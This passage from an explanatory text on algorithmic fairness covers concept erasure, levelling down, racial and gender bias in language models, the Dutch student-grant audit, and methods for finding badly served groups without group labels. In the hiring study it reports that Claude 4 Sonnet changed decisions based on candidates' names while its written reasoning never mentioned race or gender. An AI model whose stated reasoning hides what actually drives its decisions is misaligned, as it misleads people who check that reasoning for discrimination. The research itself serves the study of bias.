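where d is the difference between the group averages, μ is the overall average and Σ records how the numbers vary together. Belrose and colleagues proved that no other linear edit with the same effect changes the embeddings less. It needs no trial and error, which makes it much faster and more predictable than training against an adversary.

They tested it on short biographies, using embeddings from BERT, an early language model. A classifier predicted each person's profession, and its recall for a given profession typically differed by 0.198 between women and men. Erasure reduced the gap to 0.084 and lowered accuracy only from 79.3% to 77.3%. But when they retrained the classifier on the edited embeddings, the gap rose to 0.158.

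A likely reason is that the groups' averages can match overall but differ among people with the same label, a problem that *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) studies. In the loan table, for example, a number might average 5 in group A among both the creditworthy applicants and the others. In group B it might average 8 for the 16 creditworthy applicants and 3 for the other 24. The overall average in B is also 5, so LEACE would remove nothing. But among creditworthy applicants, the only people equal opportunity compares, the average is 5 in A and 8 in B. A neural network can also pick up patterns that no linear classifier can, and Belrose and colleagues doubt that any practical method could erase all of them without damaging the embedding.

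### Levelling down

The bank has two simple ways to reduce the equal-opportunity gap between groups A and B from 30 points to zero. It can raise A's cut-off until only 60% of A's creditworthy applicants get loans, which turns away about 13 good borrowers and helps nobody in group B. Or it can lower B's cut-off until 90% of B's creditworthy applicants get loans, which approves about 5 more good borrowers, along with some people who will not repay.

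*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) uses the term "levelling down" for making one group worse off without helping another, and argues that standard methods normally have this result. Those methods look for the smallest loss of accuracy, and reversing doubtful decisions adds the fewest expected errors. Refusing somebody with a 52% chance of being creditworthy adds 0.04 expected errors (0.52 − 0.48), while approving somebody with a 30% chance adds 0.40. Reversing doubtful approvals in group A and doubtful refusals in group B therefore adds fewer errors than making all the changes in group B. This is why A's cut-off rose from 0.50 to 0.60 in the example with prices.

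The adversarial experiment on the Adult data produced an almost pure case:

| | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High earners correctly identified | 325 of 590 | 327 of 590 | 2,062 of 3,256 | 1,840 of 3,256 |
| Low earners wrongly identified as high earners | 120 of 4,831 | 313 of 4,831 | 697 of 7,604 | 533 of 7,604 |

If these predictions decided who got a loan, 222 men who merited one would lose it, two more women who merited one would get it, and 193 more low-earning women would be approved by mistake. Someone who read only that the gaps had nearly closed would not know this. Mittelstadt and colleagues found the same pattern, with one group's rate rising and the other's falling, when they ran standard examples from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. They point out that researchers usually report only the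 gap, which hides the drop.

The harm is clearest in medicine. If a cancer screening tool misses more cancers in Black patients than in White ones, making it miss more in White patients would close the gap without finding a single extra cancer. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting a floor for every group instead, such as

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = g) ≥ 0.90 for every group g

Because this rule sets a floor, making a model do worse for group A does not help to meet it. Applying such a floor to approval rates in the Adult data raised the rate for women to match the rate for men, which did not fall. This approach usually produces more errors for the same reduction in the gap, and somebody has to decide how high the floor should be.

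The case for a floor is weaker in lending. A missed cancer is always bad for the patient, but a loan can harm a borrower who cannot repay it. A bank with a fixed sum to lend also cannot approve more people in group B without refusing some in group A. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept reductions that are necessary to help another group, and do not count them as levelling down. They also say temporary levelling down can be useful as a protest, as when Benton County, Oregon, stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the state had settled whether same-sex couples could marry.

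American law can permit levelling down while forbidding the alternative. In *Palmer v. Thompson* (1971), the US Supreme Court let the city of Jackson, Mississippi, close its public swimming pools instead of opening them to Black residents. But a US lender that lowered the cut-off for one ethnic group would run into the same ban on using race that rules out the more accurate risk model from the lending audit. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 also forbids employers to use different cut-off scores for different races or sexes in employment tests. EU law, which aims at substantive equality, is less accommodating of levelling down, though Mittelstadt and colleagues call the legal position complex.

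A model trained under a constraint or against an adversary does not need a person's group as an input once training is finished, which may make these methods look legally safer. But Mittelstadt and colleagues cite research by Michael Lohaus and others in which different methods of enforcing demographic parity produced statistically indistinguishable decisions about individuals. The legal difference between these methods may therefore be larger than the practical one.

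### Correcting a language model

Language models produce text on any subject, so developers cannot correct a model with a cut-off unless they are using it for a single decision. The four main alternatives differ in how much access to the model they require.

A developer can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller collection of texts. These might be pairs of texts that differ only in the group, such as job applications from "Emily" and "Lakisha", with the same answer to each. These pairs are the counterfactual twins described earlier, and the developer still has to decide what besides the name should change.

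In preference training, people or another model compare pairs of answers, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. This is a large part of what companies call alignment training. It can discourage openly prejudiced answers, but a rater comparing two answers to the same question is unlikely to notice that a model scores some people slightly lower across thousands of cases.

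Anyone who uses a model can add an instruction to the prompt, such as a reminder that discrimination is illegal. Editing the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a text, requires access to the model itself, which only the developer has unless it has published the weights.

### Prejudice that remains after alignment training

In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues tested models for racial prejudice without mentioning race. They gave the models short texts in African American English or Standardized American English and asked what the writer was like. In one pair, the first text began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" and the second "I am so happy". In many pairs, both texts had the same meaning, so any difference in the answers for those pairs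 came from the dialect.

Researchers tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. When they asked GPT-4 directly about African Americans, it most strongly favoured the adjectives "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". For writers of African American English, it most strongly favoured "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". Across the models, the adjectives for writers of the dialect most closely resembled the stereotypes white Americans reported in surveys in 1933, and were on average even more negative.

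In hypothetical decisions, the models also suggested less prestigious jobs for speakers of African American English, and more often chose to convict them of crimes and sentence them to death. Larger models did no better. Preference training improved models' open statements about Black people but not their judgments of the dialect, so the gap between the two widened. Hofmann and colleagues tested whether a general bias against dialects or non-standard grammar was responsible, and found that it could not adequately explain the results. The models they tested are now old, and current ones may not give the same answers. Still, the study shows that a model can pass a test that names a group and fail one that only hints at it.

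*Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024; journal version 2025) found a similar split using a test adapted from psychology. The researchers gave a model two names, such as John and Sara, and asked it to match each with words from a list that might include "professional", "baby" and "kitchen". Most models that passed tests of open prejudice still paired the names and words along stereotyped lines. "Implicit bias" here means such associations, which need not be errors or lead to unfair treatment. *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) reports the same pattern for ChatGPT, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1.

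It is less clear how much these associations matter. A model trained on human writing will pick up which words people connect with "Sara", and it may rely on those associations in a matching task with few other clues. When a recruiter supplies a full application, the name may count for much less. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026), an early-stage study in which a language model acted as a recruiter, found that the model gave minimal weight to gender and ethnicity.

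Simple follow-up questions can also help. *Could you be wrong* (2025) describes asking ChatGPT that question after it had made stereotyped associations. ChatGPT immediately pointed out the bias in them, but this helps only if somebody thinks to ask. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that letting models reason before answering reduces such associations, but only in some cases.

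### Prompts and internal edits in hiring

Karvonen and Marks compared instructions with edits to a model's internals in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025). They gave models real résumés from information technology, changing only the name to suggest a different race or gender, and asked whether to interview each applicant. Every prompt included one of four warnings against discrimination. In this simple set-up the warnings worked, and interview rates for Black and White candidates differed by less than two percentage points in all four open models.

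The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With the same warnings, the gap for Mistral Small 24B grew from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they had to answer yes or no. Asking the models to reason first removed these gaps, but they returned when the researchers also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

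Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the language about diversity on Meta's careers page was the cause, but deleting it made little difference. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the name changed, yet its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender, so an employer checking that reasoning for discrimination would have found no sign of it.

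For the internal edit, Karvonen and Marks ran the open models on a separate set of artificial examples and recorded the average activations for each group. The difference between two groups' averages, after rescaling, gives a direction, u, that stands for race or gender. During use, the program changes each activation v to

new v = v − (v·u − b) × u

where v·u measures how far v lies along the direction and b is the midpoint between the two groups. If texts about White candidates average 2 along the race direction and texts about Black candidates average 6, every activation moves to 4. This is closely related to LEACE. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that a common way of deleting a concept from activations is a special case of it, in which the numbers are uncorrelated, vary equally and average zero.

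The edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually to below one. It also worked when the résumés had no names and indicated race only through membership of a college's alumni group. Before the edit, models had favoured candidates linked to Howard or Morehouse, both historically Black institutions, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. The edit was derived from examples unrelated to colleges, so its success suggests that the models were responding to race and not just to the colleges' reputations.

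On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, two of the four models lost less than half a percentage point, while Gemma-3 27B lost 1.1 points and the smaller Gemma-3 12B lost 3.7. Setting the direction to zero, a cruder edit, left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. The experiments covered only Black and White candidates and only men and women, and mostly left out the job descriptions a real recruiter would use. Still, the comparison favours internal edits for anyone who can make them. A company that rents a closed model has to rely on prompts, and should at least test them with its own job adverts and company details.

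These gaps run in the opposite direction from the prejudice Hofmann and colleagues found. The studies used different models and different signals of race, so both results can be true. Preference training may have taught models to treat Black people more favorably when a name made race obvious, without changing how the models responded to dialect, but neither study tested this. A developer who assumed that Black applicants were always at a disadvantage, and corrected for it, could have widened the gap in the hiring experiment.

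### When treating groups alike is the mistake

Most of these corrections try to make a model ignore which group a person belongs to. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* that this is wrong in many situations. Compulsory military service in the United States applies only to men, so a model that gives men and women the same answer about it misinforms one group. Calling a Muslim person a terrorist may do more harm than calling a girl a terrorist because it draws on a stereotype, and a content moderator may want to consider that.

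Wang and colleagues wrote 16,000 questions covering eight such situations and put them to ten models. They separate questions of fact, such as who is subject to the draft, from questions of value, such as which insult is worse. The developer can correct a wrong answer about the draft by consulting the law, but an answer about insults depends on a moral view that the developer has to choose and defend. Both kinds of question differ from tests like the one with John and Sara, which measure only associations. The study found that the ability to recognise relevant differences is separate from performance on other fairness tests, and that existing methods for reducing bias can weaken that ability.

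*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) suggests a more hopeful explanation. Models may often be able to recognise the relevant differences, but fall back on equal treatment when they have to identify a difference and decide what follows from it in a single step. The researchers split the task in two, asking first which differences between the groups matter in the situation and only then for a decision. This worked better than single-step prompts on four benchmarks with ten models. Asking about differences first might encourage a model to find some where none are relevant, so a developer would also need to test the method on questions where equal treatment is correct.

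The same caution applies to internal edits. Karvonen and Marks designed theirs for decisions such as whom to interview, not to remove everything a model knows about race or gender. A hospital that applied such an edit to every question might get worse advice about diabetes screening, because a patient's ethnic group affects the risk.

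## Finding badly served groups without group labels

Nearly all the methods described so far need someone to record, or at least guess, each person's group. Where those records are missing, or leave out the people a system serves worst, an auditor can look for badly served people directly. Some methods for doing this only report what they find, while others also correct the model.

### Splitting the data where treatment varies most

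Hierarchical bias-aware clustering (HBAC) starts from a measure that the auditor chooses, such as 1 for every applicant the bank refuses and 0 for every applicant it approves. The program puts everyone into a single cluster, then splits it in two by grouping people with similar recorded facts. It then repeatedly splits the cluster in which the measure varies most, until any further split would leave a cluster below a minimum size. If the bank refuses a share p of a cluster, the measure's standard deviation is √(p × (1 − p)), which is largest when p is one half. The program therefore first splits the clusters with the most even mix of refusals and approvals.

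Some of the differences between the resulting clusters will be due to chance. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) simulated 1,000 people in five clusters that did not truly differ on the measure. HBAC still produced clusters that differed substantially on the data used to form them, but the differences disappeared on new data. The researchers therefore form clusters on one part of the data and test them on the rest.

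They also correct for testing several clusters at once. If an auditor runs five independent tests at the usual 5% level and there are no real differences, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so a difference in any of the five clusters counts only if it is significant at the 1% level. This makes real differences harder to detect.

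### The Dutch student-grant audit

Between 2012 and 2023, the Dutch Executive Agency for Education (DUO) scored students to help decide whom to investigate for misuse of a grant. The grant was for students who lived away from their parents, and some claimed it without really living at the address they gave. The score came from a simple rule and involved no machine learning:

score = education factor × (points for age and distance from parents + an adjustment for certain age records)

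The education factor ran from 0.8 for university students to 1.2 for students in the lowest levels of vocational education. Students usually got more points if they were younger or lived closer to their parents. A 21-year-old living three kilometres from their parents got 65 points. With no other adjustment, multiplying by the education factor gave 78 for a student in basic vocational education and 52 for a university student. DUO treated scores of 60 or more as high risk, so it would have flagged only the vocational student.

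The rule did not mention ethnicity. After concerns about bias arose, DUO asked the national statistics office for figures on students' origins, and the organisation Algorithm Audit used them to check the system. The rule had disadvantaged students with a non-European migration background, meaning those who were born outside Europe or had at least one parent who was. In 2024 the education minister apologised on behalf of the government for indirect discrimination and announced €61 million in compensation. By then, more than 350,000 students had received a risk score.

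Holstege and colleagues, several of whom work at Algorithm Audit, went back to the case to see whether HBAC would have pointed to the same students without any data on origin. They used records from 2014 and left out students whom the rule could not score, which left 214,599. The program found three clusters:

| Cluster | Students | Typical members | Flagged as high risk | Estimated non-European background |
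|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56,354 | University students, usually living far from their parents | 3% | 10% |
| 2 | 123,203 | Students in higher professional education | 19% | 17% |
| 3 | 35,042 | Vocational students, often living near their parents | 50% | 41% |

The last column is an estimate because the researchers had no individual data on origin. The statistics office gave them the share of students with a non-European background for each combination of education, age and distance, and the researchers averaged these shares over the members of each cluster. If background made no difference to flagging within a cluster, the table would imply that DUO flagged about 28% of students with a non-European background and 18% of the others.

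To test the clusters, Holstege and colleagues held back a fifth of the data, 42,920 students. For each cluster they used a chi-square test, which measures how surprising a difference between two shares would be if only chance were at work. DUO had flagged 49.5% of the students in cluster 3 and 14.0% of those outside it, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. The difference for cluster 2 was also clearly significant, although its share was only two points lower than that of everyone else (18.9% against 20.8%). With samples this large, even a small difference is statistically significant, so the test is little help in judging which differences matter. Data from 2019 showed a similar pattern, with two clusters in which DUO had flagged 17% and 46% of the students.

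This was a fairly easy case, however, because HBAC grouped students by the same three facts that the scoring rule used, so clusters that differed on those facts were almost certain to differ in their scores. The 41% in the last column is more revealing, but it came from the kind of data the tool is designed to work without. An auditor without those figures would have learned that DUO was mostly flagging vocational students who lived near their parents, but would still have had to find out who those students were.

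The researchers say that the tool alone cannot establish discrimination. Under EU law, DUO could have justified the rule by showing that it was an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. Preventing misuse of grants is presumably a legitimate aim. Whether the rule was necessary depends partly on how well it predicted misuse, but the researchers had outcomes for only the 3,179 students whom DUO had checked by hand. Someone with legal and practical knowledge has to weigh such questions, using the clusters only as a starting point.

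### Clustering what a model has learned

Photographs have no columns such as age or distance to group people by, but a model's embeddings can be used instead. Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, proposed a method called GEORGE. It trains an ordinary model and clusters the embeddings of examples that share a label. It then trains a new model to do as well as possible on whichever cluster has the highest error.

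Clustering embeddings can reveal badly served groups because a model computes its prediction from the embedding. If the model makes more mistakes on one kind of picture than on another with the same label, the embeddings of the two kinds must differ somewhat, so a clustering program may be able to separate them.

A common test is Waterbirds, a set of composite pictures that show a waterbird or a landbird against water or land. In the training data, 95% of the birds have the matching background, and only 56 pictures show a waterbird on land. An ordinary model partly learns to recognise the background. In GEORGE's tests, such a model was right about 97% of all pictures but only 63% of those in the worst-served group. One of GEORGE's clusters contained 95% of the waterbirds on land, but they made up only 15% of that cluster. The model's accuracy on the worst cluster was 77%, so a developer without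 group labels would have noticed a serious problem but underestimated it.

Retraining raised accuracy in the worst-served group to 76%, compared with 91% for a model trained with the true group labels. GEORGE did less well at recognising blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where the worst-served group was blond men. Accuracy for that group rose from 41% to 52%, compared with 86% with true labels. It also reached 86% when Sohoni and colleagues clustered embeddings from a different, much more broadly trained model, but those embeddings worked worse than the original ones on Waterbirds. A developer without group labels would struggle to know which embeddings to use.

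### Using a first model's mistakes

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, skip the clustering. They train a model briefly, so that it learns mainly the easiest patterns, and collect every training example it gets wrong. They then train a second model on data in which those examples are repeated many times. In the Waterbirds dataset, waterbirds on land made up 1.2% of the training pictures but 19% of the first model's mistakes. The second model correctly classified 87% of the worst-served group, compared with 73% for ordinary training, but average accuracy was 93% instead of 97%. Across four datasets, the method closed three quarters of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ordinary training and training with group labels.

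But the method still needs some group labels. The developer has to decide how long to train the first model and how many times to repeat the examples it got wrong. Liu and colleagues chose the settings that worked best for the worst-served group in a small labelled sample. When they chose the settings with the best average accuracy instead, accuracy in that group fell to 62.5%, worse than with ordinary training. A sample of 119 labelled pictures was enough for Waterbirds, so the labelling takes little work, but somebody must first suspect that the background is causing errors.

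Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, use a first model differently. Their method, EIIL, divides the training data into two sets in which the first model's outputs mean something as different as possible. If that model judges birds by their background, one set will mostly contain birds on matching backgrounds and the other mostly birds on the wrong ones. A second model then looks for features that mean the same in both sets:

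P(Y = 1 | features, set 1) = P(Y = 1 | features, set 2)

This resembles calibration within groups, except that the two discovered sets take the place of groups. For Waterbirds, the researchers instead treated the sets as groups and trained a model to do well on the worse-served one.

| Method | Ordinary training | Without group labels in training | With group labels in training |
|---|---|---|---|
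| GEORGE | 63% | 76% | 91% |
| EIIL | 60% | 79% | 85% |
| Just Train Twice | 73% | 87% | 91% |

The table shows accuracy for the worst-served group in Waterbirds. The first column differs between studies, so the rows are only roughly comparable. All three methods improve accuracy a good deal, but none does as well as training with the true group labels.

EIIL also depends on the first model relying on the misleading feature. Creager and colleagues tested it on coloured handwritten digits. In the training data, colour predicted the label better than shape did, but in the test data the link with colour was reversed. An ordinary model learned colour and got 14% of the test pictures right. EIIL got 68%, and the highest possible score was 75% because some labels were deliberately wrong. When the researchers made the labels more reliable, shape became the better predictor. The first model then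 learned shape, so EIIL treated shape as the feature to avoid and failed.

### Protecting the worst-off without knowing who they are

A model that serves a small group badly may drive its members away. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a speech recogniser that misunderstands people with a minority accent. Some of them stop using it, so the next version is trained on fewer examples of their speech, and more of them leave. In one simulation, two groups began with 1,000 people each and equally good results. One group became slightly smaller by chance, and after 500 rounds of retraining it had almost disappeared from the data.

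Their remedy follows the philosopher John Rawls, who argued for making the worst-off group as well off as possible. Nobody has to know which group that is, only how small it might be. A simple version of the idea uses the following fact. If every group makes up at least a share α of the population, then

error rate in any group ≤ error rate among the share α of people whom the model serves worst

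Suppose a model makes 20 mistakes on the 100 applicants in the loan table, one per person. The smaller group has 40 members, so α is 0.40, and the 40 worst-served people include all 20 whom the model gets wrong. Neither group can have an error rate above 50%. If the mistakes are spread evenly, each group's real rate is 20%, so the limit can be far above the real rate. Training the model to do better on its worst-served 40 people still lowers the limit for every possible group of that size.

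The 40 worst-served people may have nothing in common, though, and training may concentrate on odd cases. Liu and colleagues tried this on Waterbirds and reached 76% accuracy in the worst-served group. The set of worst-served pictures kept changing during training and at times included only a fifth of the waterbirds on land.

Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, concentrate on mistakes that a simple rule can describe. A second model, the adversary, sees each person's recorded facts and label and gives high values, f, to the kinds of people on whom the first model does badly. Each of the n people then counts in training with

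weight = 1 + n × f / (sum of f over everyone)

In the earlier district example, the model refused everyone in the south, including 21 creditworthy people. If the adversary assigns those 21 a value of 1 and everyone else 0, each of the 21 gets a weight of 1 + 100/21, or about 5.8. The model then approves southerners, and the adversary searches for where the model now makes errors. Fourteen of the 21 belong to group B, although the adversary had no access to the group column. On three standard datasets, the method improved predictions for the worst-served protected groups.

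None of these methods can distinguish a badly served person from a wrongly labelled one. If the officers misjudged 12 creditworthy people in group B, training a model harder on its apparent mistakes pushes it towards refusing those 12. Scattered label errors may be too irregular for the adversary to learn, but it can learn the pattern that prejudice against one group produces. Lahoti and colleagues report that their method performs worse when labels are unreliable.

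*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) sets out a guarantee called multicalibration. It requires scores to be approximately calibrated in every group in a large collection, for example every group that a short rule about the recorded facts can describe:

P(Y = 1 | R = r, member of S) ≈ r, for every group S in the collection and every score r

One way to achieve this is to look for a group whose scores are too high or too low, adjust them, and repeat until none is left. In an earlier example, group B consisted of two communities with base rates of 60% and 20%. A score of 0.40 for everyone in B matches the group's overall rate, but it is too low for the first community and too high for the second. If the records show which community each person belongs to, multicalibration corrects the scores to about 0.60 and 0.20.

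The paper proves that such scores exist for any collection of sufficiently large groups, and that the model producing them needs to be only slightly more complicated than the descriptions of the groups. The result covers only groups that can be identified from the recorded facts, and it assumes the labels are correct.

*Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (Cai, Khalili and Zhang, 2025) describes a method that learns the groups and a separate model for each group at the same time. The aim is for every group to get predictions at least as good from its own model as from a shared model or any other group's model. This avoids levelling down, since no group gets worse predictions for the sake of equality. But the aim applies to the learned groups, which may cut across ethnic groups or sexes. Women in group B could be spread over several learned groups and get poor predictions in all of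 them.

### What the data cannot reveal

EIIL failed on the second set of digits because it had to assume that the first model had learned the wrong feature. *ZIN* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) proved that every method of this kind needs some such assumption. These methods try to separate spurious features, whose link with the label changes from one setting to another, from stable ones, which is impossible from the data without further information.

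Their counterexample has two yes-or-no features, which we can call a steady job and a northern address. Suppose a bank has pooled the repayment records of two branches without noting which branch each record came from. A borrower's job "matches" if they have a steady job and repaid, or have none and defaulted. Their address matches if they live in the north and repaid, or live in the south and defaulted.

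| What matches | Share of borrowers |
|---|---|
| Both job and address | 63.75% |
| Address only | 21.25% |
| Job only | 11.25% |
| Neither | 3.75% |

The job matches for 75% of borrowers and the address for 85%. Two different histories produce exactly these figures:

| | Job matches (branch 1 / branch 2) | Address matches (branch 1 / branch 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Job is the stable feature | 75% / 75% | 80% / 90% |
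| Address is the stable feature | 80% / 70% | 85% / 85% |

The averages are 75% and 85% in both histories, and their product is the 63.75% in the first row of the earlier table. If the bank opens a third branch, it should rely on jobs under one history and on addresses under the other. A million more pooled records would fit both histories equally well, but one extra column recording the branch would show which one is true.

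Lin and colleagues built both histories with coloured digits. When shape was the stable feature, EIIL got 67% of the test pictures right. When colour was the stable feature, it got 18%, while an ordinary model got 80%. A method that knew which setting each training picture came from got 66% when shape was stable and 85% when colour was. They also proved that, for any pooled data of this kind, one can construct another history that produces the same data but has different stable features.

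An auditor can still find a cluster with many mistakes, since that only requires counting, but the result limits what the auditor can conclude about the cause. Lin and colleagues propose using extra information that many datasets include, such as the time or place of each record, and derive conditions under which this is enough to identify the stable features.

*Discover and Mitigate Multiple Biased Subgroups in Image Classifiers* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) cites the theorem as a reason to guide the search with the classifier's own errors and scores. This can help in practice, but a classifier trained on the same pooled data provides no independent information about which features are stable, so its errors are useful only if it has relied on unstable ones.

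### Correcting the group that shows the gap

Rebalancing data by sex can fail to close a performance gap between men and women. One chest X-ray model diagnosed disease better in one sex, and rebalancing did not help. Later research traced the difference to chest drains and ECG wires. The model had treated them as signs of disease, and they appeared in different proportions in men and women.

In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) recreated this situation in four datasets of pictures and text. In their X-ray data, the model had to recognise fluid around the lungs, and pacemakers gave it a misleading clue. They tried four correction methods on each dataset and varied only the groups the methods used. Correcting by the group that showed the gap, such as sex, made overall performance worse than no correction in 10 of the 16 experiments.

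Grouping by the cause worked much better. The table shows accuracy in the worse-served of the two visible groups, averaged over the two methods that reweight data:

| Groups used for the correction | Accuracy | Gap between the visible groups |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.705 | 0.064 |
| The visible group (such as sex) | 0.694 | 0.072 |
| Misleading clue and label (such as pacemaker and diagnosis) | 0.779 | 0.032 |
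| All three | 0.792 | 0.020 |

The difference between the first two rows is no larger than the variation between training runs, but the gains in the last two are much larger. Correcting by sex was therefore a poor way to help the worse-served sex.

Alloula and colleagues explain this by how closely reweighting can bring the training data to an unbiased distribution, in which the clue is unrelated to the label. A scan counts as a match if the patient has both a pacemaker and disease, or neither. In the proportions they used, a set of 400 scans, half from each sex, would have 190 matches among the 200 scans of one sex and 160 among the 200 of the other, for a total of 350 matches and 50 mismatches. In unbiased data, half the scans would match.

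The data already contain equal numbers of each sex, so balancing by sex changes nothing, and 87.5% of the scans still match. Even if a model were trained only on the less affected sex, 80% of its scans would match. If the developer instead groups scans by pacemaker and diagnosis and gives each combination equal weight, every mismatch counts seven times as much as a match. Matches and mismatches then each have a total weight of 350, and the pacemaker no longer predicts disease. However, 40 of the 50 mismatches come from one sex, so the data remain slightly unbalanced until the developer balances sex, pacemaker and diagnosis together.

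The researchers measured the remaining distance from the unbiased distribution as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. The divergence was 0.527 in the training data, and correcting by sex left it unchanged. Correcting by the clue and the label reduced it to 0.113, and correcting by all three features reduced it to zero. Models generally did better on unbiased data when the divergence was smaller, with correlation strengths between 0.73 and 0.97.

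A developer can use this measure only if they know the cause of the bias and what unbiased data would look like. The researchers knew both because they had built the bias into the data. They studied only misleading clues, not wrong labels or missing groups. Outside such experiments, someone has to look at the X-rays and notice the wires. The choice of groups also mattered for Just Train Twice, because the small sample used to choose its settings has to be labelled with the right groups.

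Alloula and colleagues found that random groups generally made results worse, though often only slightly, so they are not a safe fallback. Sohoni and colleagues had expected training on meaningless clusters to do about as well as ordinary training. Alloula and colleagues also found that correction still worked well with up to about 10% of the group labels wrong, and that dividing useful groups more finely did no harm.

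### What a found group means

A cluster with poor results can reflect a disadvantage, chance, or a difference that nobody objects to. Fresh data can largely rule out chance, but telling the other two apart requires finding out who or what is in the cluster.

GEORGE's results on skin-cancer pictures show how varied the groups it finds can be. Nearly half the pictures of harmless lesions included a brightly coloured patch, which made them easy for the model. Its AUC was 0.956 overall but 0.920 on pictures without patches. In most runs, GEORGE also divided the harmless lesions without patches into a group that had mostly needed a biopsy to diagnose and a group that mostly had not. The AUC on the biopsy cases was only 0.872. Doctors also find these cases harder, so the lower figure may reflect real difficulty rather than unfair treatment of any group of patients. It still matters because a hospital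 that chose a cut-off from the overall results would miss more cancers among difficult cases than it expected. In another test, GEORGE divided handwritten sevens into two styles, a difference that probably needs no correction.

Newer tools find more clusters but still don't identify what the members of each cluster have in common. Rahman and Ogbuokiri (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Subgroups*, link chest X-rays with similar embeddings into a network and divide it where the links are weakest. They found stable groups with performance gaps that checks by demographic group had missed. The X-rays in such a group could come from older patients, sicker patients or one machine, and each case would call for a different response.

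Describing the groups in words makes this work easier. The method of Zhang, Feng and colleagues retrieves captioned pictures that resemble a badly served group and uses a language model to summarise the captions. It can separate several such groups within one category. In one example, a model recognised 55% of aquatic mammals overall but only 34% of beavers and 37% of whales. In another, a model failed to recognise a gymnastics balance beam when the picture contained no children.

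Even a clear description of a cluster may not settle whether anyone has been treated unfairly. If the bank ran HBAC on its refusals, it might find one cluster of people who had asked for very large loans relative to their incomes and another of people with steady jobs who lived in the south. The bank could have refused 70% of each group, but its refusals of the southerners would need much more explanation.

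## Using categories learned from data in place of human labels

The audits in the last section used learned clusters to find badly served people, and left humans to judge what the clusters meant. Some researchers hope to go further and have models form their own categories. This might work better when loan officers' labels carry prejudice, or when a category such as "Asian" hides large differences in health. *A study on the distribution of social biases in self-supervised learning* (2022) explains why one would expect models trained without labels to avoid the bias that other models absorb from human labels. The training pictures may still contain social biases, though, and training without labels takes so many pictures that developers often cannot check them.

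### How a model forms its own categories

In self-supervised training, a program makes an exercise out of the data, so nobody has to write down the right answers. A method called SwAV does this with pictures. It makes two altered copies of each photograph, for instance by cropping it differently and changing its colours. A network turns each copy into an embedding and compares it with a set of reference points called prototypes, which it also learns. Training then adjusts the network so that the embedding of one copy predicts which prototypes the other copy matches. The predicted probability of prototype k is

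P(k) = exp(z · c_k / τ) / (sum of exp(z · c_j / τ) over all prototypes j)

where z is the embedding, c_k is the prototype, z · c_k measures how similar they are, and a small τ exaggerates differences. With two prototypes, similarities of 0.8 and 0.6, and τ = 0.1, the probabilities are 88% and 12%. A further step spreads the pictures over the prototypes, because otherwise the network could succeed by matching every picture to the same one. Photographs with similar content end up close together, although nobody has told the network what they show.

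A developer can then group the embeddings into clusters. In k-means, a common method, the developer chooses the number of clusters, k, and the program places k centres among the embeddings. It assigns each item to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of the items assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing.

### What people still choose

The developer chooses the data and the features, and in SwAV also the alterations. Changing the colours of the copies, for example, trains the network to treat colour as unimportant. The choice of distance can matter just as much. Suppose the bank wants to divide four applicants into two clusters:

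| Applicant | Income | Years in job |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 1 |
| 2 | 21,000 | 10 |
| 3 | 40,000 | 1 |
| 4 | 41,000 | 10 |

If the bank enters incomes in thousands and measures straight-line distance, applicant 1 is about 9 units from applicant 2 and 20 from applicant 3, so k-means groups people by income. If it enters incomes in tens of thousands, the distances are 9 and 2, and k-means groups people by time in the job. Analysts usually avoid this dependence on units by rescaling every column to the same spread, but that amounts to deciding that income and job history matter equally.

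The bank also chooses the number of clusters. If it chooses only two, the algorithm might well merge the two communities within group B, even though their base rates are very different.

Finally, the bank has to decide what to do with the clusters, which have no inherent meaning. If it approves the clusters in which officers judged most people creditworthy, it is relying on the officers' opinions again. Learned categories can replace group labels such as A and B, but a lender still needs some outcome by which to identify good risks.

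### Patients' pain instead of radiologists' grades

The best evidence for moving away from expert labels concerns knee pain. Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than other patients, even when radiologists grade their X-rays as equally severe. The extra pain may come from outside the knee, for example from stress, or the grades may miss something, since doctors developed the standard scale decades ago in white British populations.

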